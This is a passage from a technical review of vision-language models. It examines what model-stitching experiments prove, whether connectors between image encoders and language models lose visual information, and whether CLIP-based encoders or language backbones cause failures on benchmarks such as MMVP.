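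The researchers also ran the test without a source network. They drew ten random vectors, one per class, made 6,000 noisy copies of each, and fed these through a stitch layer into the digit classifier, again with full success. They then repeated this with a target network trained on ImageNet, whose accuracy on its own task was 76.1 per cent. Accuracy on the clustered noise was below 5 per cent when it entered before the first or second block, 96.6 per cent before the third, and 100 per cent at later points. They also fed ten classes of ImageNet photographs through an ImageNet network and into the last layer of a birdsong recogniser. This combined network classified the photographs with 88.4 per cent accuracy, compared with the recogniser's 78.0 per cent on birdsong.

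### Why clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues think the joints worked largely because the source's vectors formed well-separated clusters. The simplest case, with one vector per image, shows why that would suffice. Suppose the source produces a tight cluster for each of ten classes, with centres μ₁ to μ₁₀. Suppose also that the target's later layers answer k whenever they receive a vector near some point v_k. The stitch layer then only has to satisfy

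S(μ_k) = v_k for k = 1, …, 10.

An affine map can meet all ten conditions exactly if the centres are affinely independent, and ten random points in a space of nine or more dimensions almost certainly are. The equations don't depend on what the clusters mean. The experimenter can make every 7 come out as an 8 by using v_{k+1} as the target in place of v_k. Smith and colleagues also did this, by joining a network to itself with the labels shifted by one, and it worked well at the later layers. When they widened the noise around each centre so that the clusters began to overlap, accuracy fell, as this account predicts.

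The account also suggests why the random-weight control used by Bansal and colleagues did not reveal the problem. An untrained network does not cluster photographs by class, so the stitch layer has no clusters to relabel. The control rules out an overly powerful stitch layer, but it cannot distinguish shared information from clusters that the stitch layer can simply relabel.

A result in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) states the limitation exactly. Write Z_A for the source's vectors, Z_B for the vectors that the target normally receives, and Y for the label. Training a stitch layer with cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising

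I_V(Z_B → Y | Z_A),

the usable information about Y that Z_B would add for a reader who already has Z_A. It is a conditional version of the measure by Xu and colleagues, and the permitted predictors V are those that the available stitch layers make possible. On the images where colour and shape both predict the label, knowing the colour already settles Y, so the shape adds nothing and the quantity can be zero. The stitched network works, and nobody has learned whether the source represents shape. A low value speaks only to the particular Y in the formula.

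A later joint leaves less of the target model in use. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, treat stitching error as the joined model's error in excess of the target's own. If only a linear layer of the target remains, a linear stitch layer can absorb it, and the joined model's error is that of the best linear classifier on the source's vectors. Stitching at that point is equivalent to training a linear probe on the source. For nonlinear targets, they bound the excess error using kernel alignment, a score for how closely two networks match in which inputs they represent as similar. High alignment therefore limits the excess error. The bound holds only in that direction, so good stitching does not imply high alignment.

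Stitching accuracy is also an unreliable way to rank representations. Bansal and colleagues treated a gain in accuracy as evidence that the source's representation was better than the target's. Smith and colleagues swapped sources and targets and found gains in both directions at some layers, which would make each representation better than the other. They also found a gain when they joined a network to itself, so the stitch layer must have done some of the processing itself.

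### Joints that fail for want of training

Balogh and Jelasity still saw one use for task-loss training. They argued that if even this permissive method cannot join two networks, that is evidence that the networks differ. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, give reason to doubt this too, at least for large models.

The experiments used encoders of the kind found in multimodal systems. DINOv2 was trained on images alone and SigLIP2 on images with text, and both have 24 layers. The stitch layer was a two-layer perceptron, like LLaVA-1.5's connector, and the main task was to classify satellite images. With DINOv2 as the source and SigLIP2 as the target, joined after layer 2, training the stitch layer on the task loss gave only 25.1 per cent accuracy. A linear classifier on the final features of the intact models scored 46.7 per cent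 for DINOv2 and 53.5 per cent for SigLIP2. By the usual reasoning, this gap would mean that the early layers of DINOv2 were incompatible with the rest of SigLIP2.

The researchers then pretrained the stitch layer before training it on the task, and the verdict changed.

| Pretraining of the stitch layer | Joined at layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 14 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 39.4% | 62.3% | 68.6% |
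| Layer matching | 33.1% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 70.3% |
| Final-feature matching | 51.7% | 59.8% | 68.0% | 71.8% |

Both networks were the same in every row, so the difference between 25.1 and 51.7 per cent is due to training alone. Mai and colleagues suggest that the training signal weakens as it passes back from the answer through the many frozen layers, and guides a randomly initialised stitch layer poorly. The layer-matching results fit this explanation. At layer 2, a stitch layer trained by layer matching reached 49.4 per cent before any training on the task, with a linear classifier reading the final features. Training on the task then brought the stitched model down to 33.1 per cent.

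Layer matching made the discrepancy at shallow joints tiny, but the discrepancy in the final features remained much larger, presumably because the frozen layers in between amplified what was left. Final-feature matching avoids this problem by measuring the error in the final features.

The form of the stitch layer also matters. When a single matrix replaced the perceptron in the stitch from DINOv2 into SigLIP2, accuracy at layer 2 was 26.1 per cent, about as bad as with no pretraining. In the opposite direction, the matrix did almost as well as the perceptron, with 50.3 against 53.8 per cent. An experimenter who tried only matrices would have concluded that the models were compatible in only one direction. The failure of one stitch layer with one training procedure therefore does not rule out a simple map between two models.

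### What the stitch layer contributes by itself

At layer 22 the stitched models scored far above either intact model. The gain could have come from the trainable stitch layer rather than from combining the two encoders' strengths, because neither encoder had specialised in satellite images and a trainable layer anywhere in the network could help an encoder adapt to them. Mai and colleagues therefore added a self-stitch control, in which they inserted the same stitch layer at the same depth into DINOv2 alone and into SigLIP2 alone, and trained it in the same way on the same data.

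Most of the gain from joining DINOv2 to SigLIP2 also appears in the controls, where each model is stitched to itself. Joining the two at layer 22 gave 71.8 per cent, 18 points above the intact SigLIP2. DINOv2 stitched to itself scored 69.9 per cent and SigLIP2 stitched to itself scored 68.9 per cent, so combining the two encoders added only about 2 points over the better control. Mai and colleagues say that stitched models consistently beat their controls across datasets, and their results table supports this in 20 of 22 comparisons. In the other two, both on photographs of aircraft, the better control was ahead by half a point or less.

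The controls also show that adding a stitch layer can reduce performance even when both halves come from the same network. At layer 6, DINOv2 stitched to itself scored 41.5 per cent, compared with 46.7 per cent for DINOv2 without a stitch layer.

A further experiment makes it less likely that these successes are mere relabelling of clusters. Mai and colleagues trained stitch layers by final-feature matching on 1.1 million general images from LLaVA-1.5's training data. This training used no labels and did not focus on satellite images. A linear classifier on the resulting features scored 53.8 per cent on the satellite task, against 54.7 per cent when the stitch layer had learned from satellite images. Because the stitch layer never saw the labels, it could not have fitted clusters to them. The two encoders' vectors must therefore correspond in some more general way, at least at layer 22, where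 they ran this test.

When they used their weakest encoder, CLIP, as the source, the stitched model outperformed CLIP but did not match the stronger target. They suggest that a weak encoder discards information that later layers cannot recover, which would fit the data-processing inequality. Accuracy alone cannot confirm this explanation, because a badly trained joint would produce the same result. But CLIP did well as a target, so its later layers could evidently use richer input.

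### A stricter test

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) respond to Smith and colleagues in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* by changing the images used to train the stitch layer. The usual procedure tests whether the target network can use the source network's vectors. They also test whether the two networks ignore the same differences between images.

To test whether two networks rely on similar cues, researchers take a photograph, say of a cat, and a second image that starts as random noise. They adjust the second image's pixels until the source's early layers give almost the same vectors for it as for the cat, although to a person it may look nothing like a cat. They train the stitch layer to reproduce the target's own response to each of these manufactured images, then test the stitched network on ordinary photographs. If both networks rely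 on similar cues, the target also responds to the manufactured image as a cat, and the stitch layer learns a mapping that carries over to photographs. If they rely on different cues, the target's responses to the manufactured images are more or less arbitrary, and the learned mapping is useless on photographs.

Their main test used four sources and one CIFAR-10 target. The sources were the target itself, a copy trained from different starting weights, a network whose features were learned without labels, and a network trained on images in which a coloured pixel revealed the class. This last network scored barely above chance without the pixels. With ordinary stitching, all four sources agreed closely with the target at deep layers, whichever loss the researchers used. With the manufactured images, agreement fell more steeply the more a source differed from the target, and for the pixel network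 it dropped quickly to chance.

The researchers also checked whether the manufactured images were just bad training data. Stitch layers trained on the same images worked about as well as usual when the goal was to match the true labels instead of the target's responses.

Athanasiadis and colleagues also tested cues that neither network had seen before. They joined a source trained on ten ImageNet classes to the CIFAR-10 target, and added telltale pixels only to the images used for stitching. Ordinary stitch layers learned to exploit the pixels under every loss, including layer matching. The manufactured images greatly reduced this, often to nearly nothing. In some transformers, however, the version that matched only the target's outputs still exploited the pixels noticeably, and it also tended to show the highest similarity there.

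Earlier work had found that networks hardened against adversarial images (images with tiny changes designed to cause errors) are functionally similar to ordinary ones. The stricter test revealed differences between them, and pairs of hardened networks agreed with each other more than any other pairing did.

Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that no independent measure of true similarity exists, so they judged the method by whether it separates networks that ought to differ. It is hard to dispute that the pixel network should differ, but it is less clear whether hardened and ordinary networks should. All their experiments used image classifiers.

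### The connector as a stitch layer

During its alignment stage, LLaVA is a stitched network in which the frozen encoder is the source, the connector is the stitch layer and the frozen backbone is the target. The connector is trained with a task loss, because it learns by making the backbone produce the right caption.

A backbone pretrained on text alone has no early layers for images, so there is no R_B(x) for a connector to match, and no way to determine how the backbone would have responded to an image by itself. The stricter test of Athanasiadis and colleagues has nothing to compare against for the same reason. Connectors therefore have to learn by the method that, in small classifiers, tended to produce vectors unlike any the target normally receives. Only measurements on deployed systems can show whether connectors produce such vectors there too.

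So a working system does not prove that the language model receives what the encoder represents. Consider again an encoder that records only which lamp of a traffic light is lit. A connector trained on captioned photographs of vertical signals could turn "top lamp lit" into a vector to which the language model responds with "red". The system would name the colour correctly in every such photograph, and an auditor might infer that the encoder was passing colour to the language model. A signal mounted upside down, or a single lamp on its own, would expose the mistake. To learn which fact reaches the language model, the auditor needs images in which the suspected cue and the fact do not always occur together, as with colour and shape in some of the datasets that Smith and colleagues built.

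Pure relabelling is harder with captions than with ten class labels. An affine map on CLIP's vectors of 1,024 numbers can send at most 1,025 cluster centres to freely chosen points. With more clusters than that, their arrangement in the encoder has to correspond in some way to the arrangement the backbone needs. The limit is loose in practice, because the backbone accepts a range of vectors for each meaning and a perceptron is more flexible than a matrix. Still, a connector that supports thousands of different descriptions is better evidence of shared structure than a stitch layer that sorts ten classes, though only for the distinctions that the training text draws. If no caption mentions which way an arrow points, success on captions doesn't show whether the arrow's direction reaches the backbone.

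Instruction tuning weakens the inference further, because it usually trains the backbone as well. Bansal and colleagues warned against training the target model in stitching experiments, after finding that a target whose later layers were retrained could do well even with a random source. Correct answers from LLaVA after instruction tuning are therefore weaker evidence of how well CLIP and the original language model fitted together than correct answers straight after alignment.

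An auditor who replaces the encoder in an existing system has an advantage over its developers, because the old encoder and connector supply visual tokens that the backbone is known to accept. The auditor can pretrain the new connector to match those tokens, or the backbone's later vectors, before training it on the task. Given the results of Mai and colleagues, a failed replacement is weak evidence until someone has tried this pretraining. If the replacement repairs the fault, the auditor should run the equivalent of Mai and colleagues' self-stitch control by training a fresh connector for the old encoder, with the same data and the same amount of training. If that also repairs the fault, the new encoder did not cause the repair.

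## What does the connector pass on, change or lose?

Researchers learned most about what a connector can carry from systems in which they trained only the connector. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022), Merullo, Castricato and colleagues joined several image encoders, one at a time, to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model. They froze the encoder and GPT-J and trained a single matrix between them on captioned photographs.

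The three encoders were chosen to differ in how much language they were exposed to in pretraining. BEIT learned to predict hidden pieces of images, without any text. NF-ResNet learned to sort images into named classes, and CLIP learned from full captions.

| Encoder | Language in pretraining | Caption score | Correct animal named | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NF-ResNet, random weights | none | 4.8 | 0.4% | 37.4% |
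| BEIT | none | 22.3 | 13% | 31.7% |
| NF-ResNet | class names | 36.2 | 43% | 39.2% |
| CLIP | captions | 54.9 | 59% | 40.3% |

CIDEr, the caption score, measures how closely the wording matches captions written by people. The last column shows scores for prompts with four worked examples. GPT-J scored 37.0 per cent on the same questions with no image, so BEIT's visual tokens made its answers worse and CLIP's improved them by only about three points. The captions and animal names are better evidence that a matrix can carry visual content into a frozen language model.

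When the BEIT system named the wrong animal, it usually named a similar one. Its wrong answers shared about as many listed properties with the real animal as CLIP's did. Using probes, Merullo and colleagues found that BEIT's own vectors held less information about fine categories than those of the other two pretrained encoders. A version of BEIT with further training on image classification had a caption score of 51.0. Most of BEIT's shortfall therefore seems to come from the encoder's pretraining rather than from the matrix failing to carry over finer distinctions. However, the encoders supplied different numbers of visual tokens per image (2 for NF-ResNet, 144 for CLIP and 196 for BEIT), which makes them harder to compare.

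### Where visual content turns into words

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied the BEIT version of this system to find where visual content becomes words. For 1,000 photographs, they found the five vocabulary entries closest to each visual token and scored how well those words fitted the image. The average score was 19.17, compared with 19.22 for randomly drawn vectors and 27.89 for nouns that people had used to describe the same photographs. By this test, the connector's output did not correspond to words in GPT-J's vocabulary that described the images.

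They then searched inside GPT-J for the neurons that contributed most to the main noun of each caption. The score for a neuron was

g = Z · ∂y/∂Z,

where Z is the neuron's activation and y is the score that GPT-J gives the noun. A neuron ranks high if it is strongly active and the noun's score is sensitive to it. Each neuron also adds a fixed vector to the running computation, and the researchers applied GPT-J's output layer to that vector to see which words it favours. One neuron in layer 14 responded to horses in the image and favoured "horses", "racing" and "ponies". Most of the top-scoring neurons lay between layers 5 and 10 of 28.

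Ablating 6,400 of the top-scoring neurons, about 1.4 per cent of the neurons of this kind in GPT-J, cut the probability of the noun by 80 per cent on average. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers hardly changed it. Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that the translation into language happens inside the language model. The ablation is good evidence that these neurons matter, but the claim that the connector's output is not yet interpretable is based on the vocabulary test in one system, with the encoder trained without language.

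In 2024, Gaurav Verma and colleagues reached a related conclusion in *Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes to Textual Space*. They fine-tuned multimodal models on images from specialised fields such as dermatology and agriculture. The models improved, but the connector's output did not become richer in the relevant attributes, even when only the connector was trained. They inferred that the backbone models those attributes. But when only the connector was trained, the backbone did not change, so the improvement must have come through the connector. Presumably it learned to deliver the same information in a form that the backbone could use better.

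### Reading visual tokens at the input

*LatentLens* (2026) suggests that the vocabulary test used the wrong reference vectors. Schwettmann and colleagues compared visual tokens with the fixed vectors that a language model assigns to vocabulary entries before any processing. *LatentLens* instead compares them with the vectors that words acquire inside the backbone when they appear in a sentence. The researchers ran almost 3 million captions through each backbone, stored the vectors from eight layers, and interpreted each visual token by finding the stored vectors closest to it.

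Across 15 models and all the layers tested, this method gave a relevant description for 68 per cent of visual tokens. The figure was 32 per cent for the comparison with fixed input vectors and 24 per cent for the logit lens. Visual tokens straight from the connector were usually closest to text vectors from the middle of the backbone, often layer 8 or 16. Replacing the perceptron in the connector with a single matrix made no substantial difference, and neither did using DINOv2, an encoder trained without language. The 15 models did not include the BEIT and GPT-J system, so the old result may still be right for that system, but it no longer supports a general claim that connector output is unreadable.

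The 68 per cent figure depends on a lenient standard. GPT-5 counted a token as interpretable if one of five words related to its neighbourhood, to the general scene or to something elsewhere in the image. A token can pass this test and still lack the detail needed to answer a question. Among the models trained for the study, those with DINOv2 also had mostly interpretable tokens, but their captions averaged 4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for those with CLIP or SigLIP.

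Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter standard in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*. They took tokens from inside the boxes drawn around labelled objects and checked whether the exact label was among the five input vectors closest to each token. It was for about 2 per cent of tokens at the backbone's input and about 10 per cent after layer 7. An object's tokens are therefore seldom close to its exact label, even where a related description is easy to find.

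Fan, Tong and colleagues also found that about 40 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens carry almost nothing specific to the image. Removing the largest group of these, about 30 per cent of all tokens, raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of other tokens at random lowered it to 50.1. They traced this group back to the last few layers of CLIP, where its vectors had already become nearly uniform, so finding these tokens at the connector's output does not show that the connector caused the problem.

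The early layers of the backbone seem to do little with visual tokens. When the researchers retrained LLaVA-1.5 so that these tokens entered at layer 5, the average score was 53.3, slightly above the original. This fits the report in *LatentLens* that visual tokens resemble middle-layer text. It is also compatible with the neurons that Schwettmann and colleagues found, because the connector can deliver content in roughly the form the backbone uses midway through its processing, and later neurons can turn it into particular words. The resemblance has limits, since Shukor and Cord found in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* that visual and textual tokens remain easy to tell apart inside frozen language models.

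### Neighbours before and after

None of these studies compares the connector's output directly with its input. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, did so for three models with different connectors: LLaVA, Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL. Their first measure asks whether images that the encoder represents as similar are still similar after the connector. They averaged each image's vectors into one, found its k nearest neighbours in a collection before and after the connector, and computed the overlap

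R(x, k) = |N_before(x, k) ∩ N_after(x, k)| / k.

If two of an image's three nearest neighbours stay the same, its overlap is 67 per cent. For LLaVA and Idefics2, the average overlap was between about 45 and 62 per cent, depending on the dataset and the number of neighbours compared. The paper's headline figure, that neighbours diverge by 40 to 60 per cent, comes from these results. For Qwen2.5-VL, the overlap was only about 8 to 15 per cent.

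Li and colleagues then tested whether the new neighbours were worse. They searched photographs of 200 bird species for images of the same species and measured how often at least one appeared in the first five results. After the connector, this rate fell from 21.8 to 17.2 per cent for LLaVA and from 30.8 to 25.3 per cent for Idefics2. (The paper reports LLaVA's relative drop as 41.4 per cent, but these figures make it 21 per cent.) For Qwen2.5-VL, the model whose neighbours changed most, the rate rose from 11.7 to 26.4 per cent, so a change in neighbours does not by itself show damage. Li and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-VL's encoder, which was trained further with the rest of the system, relies on the connector to arrange images by meaning.

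### Why neighbours can change while a probe still works

Suppose an encoder represents a photograph of a traffic light with two numbers, one for the lamp's colour and one for the sky's brightness. The connector is a matrix that multiplies the first number by 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged.

| Photograph | Before | After | Nearest neighbour before | Nearest neighbour after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
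| Red lamp, dark sky | (4, 0) | (0.4, 0) | red, bright | green, dark |
| Red lamp, bright sky | (4, 3) | (0.4, 3) | red, dark | green, bright |
| Green lamp, dark sky | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | green, bright | red, dark |
| Green lamp, bright sky | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | green, dark | red, bright |

Before the connector, each photograph's nearest neighbour has the same lamp colour, at a distance of 3. After it, the nearest neighbour has the same sky, at a distance of 0.4. Every nearest neighbour has changed, so the overlap at k = 1 is zero. The lamp colour can still be recovered, since a linear probe makes no mistakes before or after the connector. The probe classifies the lamp as red when the first number exceeds a threshold, which has to change from 2 to 0.2.

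The same holds for any matrix W that does not send two different encoder vectors to the same output. If a probe computes wᵀz from the encoder's vector z, then a probe with weights

w′ = W(WᵀW)⁻¹w

computes exactly the same number from Wz. In the example, the weight on colour rises from 1 to 10 to compensate for the shrinking. Distances depend on how long each direction is, whereas an unrestricted linear probe can rescale every direction.

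Conversely, the overlap can be high even when the connector loses information. Suppose the encoder's first number records colour faintly, as 0.1 for red and 0 for green, so that sky brightness already determines the nearest neighbours. A connector that deletes this number leaves every nearest neighbour unchanged, so the overlap is 100 per cent even though no later module can recover the colour.

Shrinking a direction can still cause problems in practice. Suppose the next module reads the first number with random error of standard deviation 1. With red at 4 and green at 0, a threshold halfway between them is right about 98 per cent of the time. With red at 0.4, it is right about 58 per cent of the time. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights has a similar difficulty, because the penalty discourages the weight of 10 needed to undo the shrinking. A backbone may also give too little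 weight to a faint direction. The information is then still present but less usable for that particular reader, in the sense of Xu and colleagues.

### Rebuilding the encoder's vectors

The second method in *Lost in Embeddings* looks for loss patch by patch. Li and colleagues trained a network f to reconstruct the encoder's vectors from the connector's output C, and measured for each patch i

loss(i) = ‖zᵢ − f(C(z))ᵢ‖².

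A high loss for an image patch means that its original vector is hard to recover. In one example, a user asked LLaVA for the fifth number on an object in a photograph, and it wrongly answered "18". The fifth number was 8, and patches showing it were among the ten with the highest loss.

The researchers looked for a wider pattern in photographs taken by blind and low-vision people, in which annotators had outlined the region that contains the answer to a question. LLaVA was less accurate when loss was higher inside that region, and slightly more accurate when loss was higher elsewhere. Idefics2 was wrong more often when loss was higher in either place, and Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relation. The strength of the relation followed the same order across models for captions. On COCO, a standard set of photographs, the correlation between an image's loss and its caption score was −0.21 for Idefics2,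 −0.08 for LLaVA and zero for Qwen2.5-VL.

The abstract's claim that areas of high loss reliably predict where models struggle is too strong for correlations of this size. For LLaVA, the loss accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in the ranking of captions. It is also uncertain whether the loss causes these struggles, because an image with tiny print or clutter could be hard to reconstruct and, for separate reasons, hard to answer questions about. The contrast between relevant and irrelevant patches in LLaVA is evidence against a simple version of that objection, since a generally difficult image should tend to raise the loss in both.

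A poor reconstruction can also come from the reconstruction network, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. When they compared two networks on the same LLaVA connector and the same photographs, a three-layer perceptron had an average loss of 0.050 and a somewhat larger transformer had 0.237. They used a perceptron for LLaVA and transformers for the other two models, so the ranking of the three connectors (0.087, 0.796 and 1.069 on COCO) is not a fair comparison.

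Qwen2.5-VL's loss of 1.069 is especially suspect. The researchers standardised the vectors before training, so if the loss is an average over coordinates, a network that ignored its input and always guessed the mean vector would score about 1. In that case the reconstruction failed altogether, and we could conclude nothing about the connector from the absence of any link to wrong answers.

### A probe that falls to chance

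In *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the most direct case that the connector is at fault. They tested 21 models on simple pictures while varying an object's position, size, orientation and background. One task was to name which of eight directions an arrow pointed in. To find the source of the errors, they trained linear probes on the vectors before and after the connector.

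| Model | Arrow direction, before | Arrow direction, after | Object, before | Object, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 82.6% | 11.7% | 44.2% | 3.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 91.2% | 20.7% | 40.6% | 14.1% |
| InternVL | 96.4% | 33.9% | 22.1% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 100% | 100% | 44.6% | 65.9% |

Guessing among eight directions would be right 12.5 per cent of the time, so in LLaVA-1.5 the direction seems to be lost at the connector. Fan, Wang and colleagues call the loss irrecoverable and name inadequate alignment between vision and language as the main bottleneck. As further evidence, they report that the visual tokens lie far from the text vectors in a two-dimensional plot, and that the vocabulary entries closest to these tokens are mostly unrelated to the image.

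The further observations are weak evidence of loss. *LatentLens* found relevant descriptions for most of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens by using better reference vectors, and a backbone can use a token that is far from text. The probe results are stronger evidence, but they are surprising because LLaVA-1.5's connector turns each vector of 1,024 numbers into a longer one, so its shape does not force it to discard anything. The paper gives no training details for the probes, and a probe with a strong penalty on large weights could miss a direction that the connector had shrunk but not removed. Fu and colleagues used their own probes and found that visual information was still readable well past the connector.

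The model's answers can test whether direction is lost, because a backbone can only guess at a direction that never reaches it. The paper's main results show LLaVA-1.5 identifying arrow directions with 40 to 51 per cent accuracy, which would refute the claim of total loss. But a second table, which separates central arrows from those near the edges of the picture, shows 15 and 18 per cent, close to guessing. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, it is unclear whether LLaVA-1.5 loses the direction.

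In Qwen2-VL, the probe identifies the arrow's direction perfectly after the connector, but the model answers correctly only 40 to 51 per cent of the time, so its errors on this task are mostly utilization failures. The object probe also does better after the connector than before it, so the connector must have made the object's identity easier for a linear probe to detect.

Fan, Wang and colleagues also tested backbones without any connector, by giving them grids of text in which a word such as "dog" stood among other characters. Llama 3 8B identified the word in 85 to 100 per cent of grids, depending on the background, but gave its coordinates correctly in fewer than 1 per cent. Language models read text in chunks that ignore the layout of a grid, so the grids are not quite the perfect visual input the researchers intended. The result still suggests that a better connector alone would not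 make such a backbone good at locating things.

### Measurements that would show real loss

Because a probe can miss evidence that is there, an investigator who suspects loss needs stronger tests than a failed probe.

The strictest test looks for collisions, where the connector maps different encoder vectors to the same visual tokens. The investigator prepares pairs of photographs that differ only in the lamp's colour and checks that the encoder's vectors differ clearly within each pair. If the visual tokens are then identical, the connector has removed the difference. If the connector is a single matrix, the investigator can work out what it removes from the weights alone. The matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches or shrinks each direction of the encoder's space. Only directions with a singular value of zero are lost completely, but a backbone may be unable to use a direction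 whose value is very small.

With real connectors, the outcome will usually be a matter of degree. The investigator can rescale all vectors to a common spread, train probes before and after the connector on the same images, and repeat the comparison with more flexible probes. A drop in probe performance that disappears with rescaling or a more flexible probe reflects a change of form. A drop that persists with every probe, together with answers no better than the blind baseline, is good evidence of loss. For reconstruction, a useful control is to replace the connector with a map of the same shape that is known to be invertible, because any remaining error is then due to the reconstruction network.

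### Connectors that reduce the number of tokens

The three connectors that Li and colleagues studied differ greatly in how much room they leave.

| Model and connector | Encoder's output | Visual tokens | Change in quantity of numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, perceptron per patch | 576 × 1,024 | 576 × 4,096 | × 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, merges four patches | 576 × 1,280 | 144 × 3,584 | × 0.7 |
| Idefics2, resampler | 576 × 1,152 | 64 × 4,096 | × 0.4 |

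A connector that outputs fewer numbers than it receives generally cannot preserve every possible input. It may still preserve everything that matters in real photographs, because neighbouring patches are often nearly the same. Qwen2-VL also merges patches in groups of four, and the arrow's direction was preserved.

Whether a per-patch connector such as LLaVA's preserves the lamp's colour depends only on the encoder's vector for the lamp's patch, so a test on one image carries over to any other image that yields the same vector. In a resampler, each output is, in the simplest form, a weighted average over all patches,

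t = Σᵢ aᵢ v(zᵢ), with Σᵢ aᵢ = 1,

where v is a trained map and the weights aᵢ depend on what the query matches. If a query puts a weight of 0.9 on the lamp's patch, the colour passes through almost intact. If the weights are spread evenly over 576 patches, the lamp contributes less than 0.2 per cent of the result. A crowd elsewhere in the picture can draw weight away from the lamp, so a resampler may keep its colour against a plain background and lose it in a busy street. Investigators therefore have to test it on realistic scenes, with probes that read the whole set of tokens.

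Average benchmark scores can hide this kind of loss. When Fan, Tong and colleagues randomly removed informative tokens from LLaVA-1.5, its score on general questions fell only from 58.7 to 57.2, while its score on tasks that require locating an object from a description fell from 54.0 to 48.5. Dropping tokens is cruder than resampling them, but both leave less capacity to represent details that occupy a small part of the picture.

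Loss is more strongly linked to wrong answers in Idefics2 than in LLaVA, as one would expect if Idefics2's resampler discarded needed details. But the two models also differ in encoder, backbone and training history, so the connector may not be the reason. Isolating the connector's effect would require comparing a per-patch connector with a resampler in otherwise matched models, on small objects in crowded scenes.

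## Do vision-language models fail because the encoder misses things or because the language model does not use them?

The connector is the smallest module, and most of the debate over wrong answers concerns the two larger modules it connects, the encoder and the language model. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argued that the encoder was at fault, and several later papers tried to answer that argument. Most open vision-language models (multimodal models that take images and text) used CLIP as their encoder, and the paper argued that all of these models would inherit CLIP's limitations.

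### Photographs that CLIP confuses

Besides its patch vectors, CLIP produces one summary vector for the whole image. The cosine similarity of two summary vectors measures how closely their directions match, with 1 meaning an exact match. Tong and colleagues searched two large image collections for what they called CLIP-blind pairs, which have a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, the encoder trained on images alone. They reasoned that if two images look clearly different and CLIP gives them nearly the same vector, it has probably encoded at least one of them ambiguously.

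They wrote 300 simple questions about 150 such pairs, such as whether a dog is facing left or right, and named the set MMVP. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images. Guessing therefore scores 25 per cent, and a model that gives the same answer to both images scores nothing. People answered 95.7 per cent of the questions correctly. Only GPT-4V and Gemini beat guessing, and GPT-4V scored more than 50 points below people.

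To connect these failures with CLIP, the researchers had GPT-4 sort the questions into nine groups by the kind of visual detail they tested, including orientation, counting and viewpoint. They then tested ten CLIP-type encoders on matching the images in each pair to their descriptions. Larger encoders and more training data helped with only two kinds of detail, colour and the state of objects, and the best encoder matched 39.3 per cent of pairs correctly. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP, tended to do badly on the same kinds of detail as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7.

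Tong and colleagues also changed the encoder. They retrained LLaVA with visual tokens from both CLIP and DINOv2, interleaved in their original spatial order.

| System | Image size | Visual tokens | MMVP pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, CLIP | 224 × 224 | 256 | 5.5% |
| LLaVA, CLIP | 336 × 336 | 576 | 6.0% |
| LLaVA, CLIP and DINOv2 | 224 × 224 | 512 | 16.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5, CLIP | 336 × 336 | 576 | 24.7% |
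| LLaVA-1.5, CLIP and DINOv2 | 224 × 224 | 512 | 28.0% |

Enlarging the image more than doubled the number of tokens but barely changed LLaVA's score, so the rise to 16.7 per cent probably comes from what DINOv2 adds. This is good evidence that the encoder influences the failures, since a different encoder fixed some of them.

The LLaVA-1.5 results weaken the case for blaming the encoder. At the larger image size, LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5 both use CLIP, yet LLaVA-1.5 scores 24.7 per cent and LLaVA 6.0. They differ in their connectors, backbone versions and instruction data, which grew from 158,000 examples to 665,000. Changes outside the encoder therefore gained 18.7 points, while adding DINOv2 to LLaVA-1.5 gained 3.3, or about five pairs. The correlation is also weak evidence, because it rests on nine data points and could have a shared cause. Captions seldom mention details such as which way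 a dog faces, and that gap could hold back CLIP and the rest of the system separately.

### Better answers from the same encoder

Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5 7B, which uses CLIP's image encoder with the same weights. They scored CLIP by the similarity between its image and caption vectors, and LLaVA-1.5 by the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether the picture matched the caption. LLaVA-1.5 got 36.0 per cent of pairs right on the MMVP benchmark, and CLIP got 14.0. On photographs in which one object is to the left or right of another, LLaVA-1.5 got 93.2 per cent of pairs right and CLIP got 1.9. A language model cannot recover visual detail that its encoder has lost, so the encoder's output must have contained the detail needed to tell these pictures apart.

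Much of that detail is in the patch vectors, which LLaVA-1.5 uses, whereas Tong and colleagues had compared summary vectors. Li, Koh and Du trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 that received only the summary vector. It got 8.7 per cent of the left-right pairs correct, compared with 68.9 per cent for a version trained the same way on patch vectors.

Even for summary vectors, high similarity between two images is weak evidence that the encoder missed the difference between them. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still 0.32 apart, which may be enough for a classifier that weights the right direction to distinguish them. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) adds that two images with opposite labels may share enough other content to justify the high similarity. For example, two photographs of a dog on a lawn are mostly alike even if the dog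 faces opposite ways.

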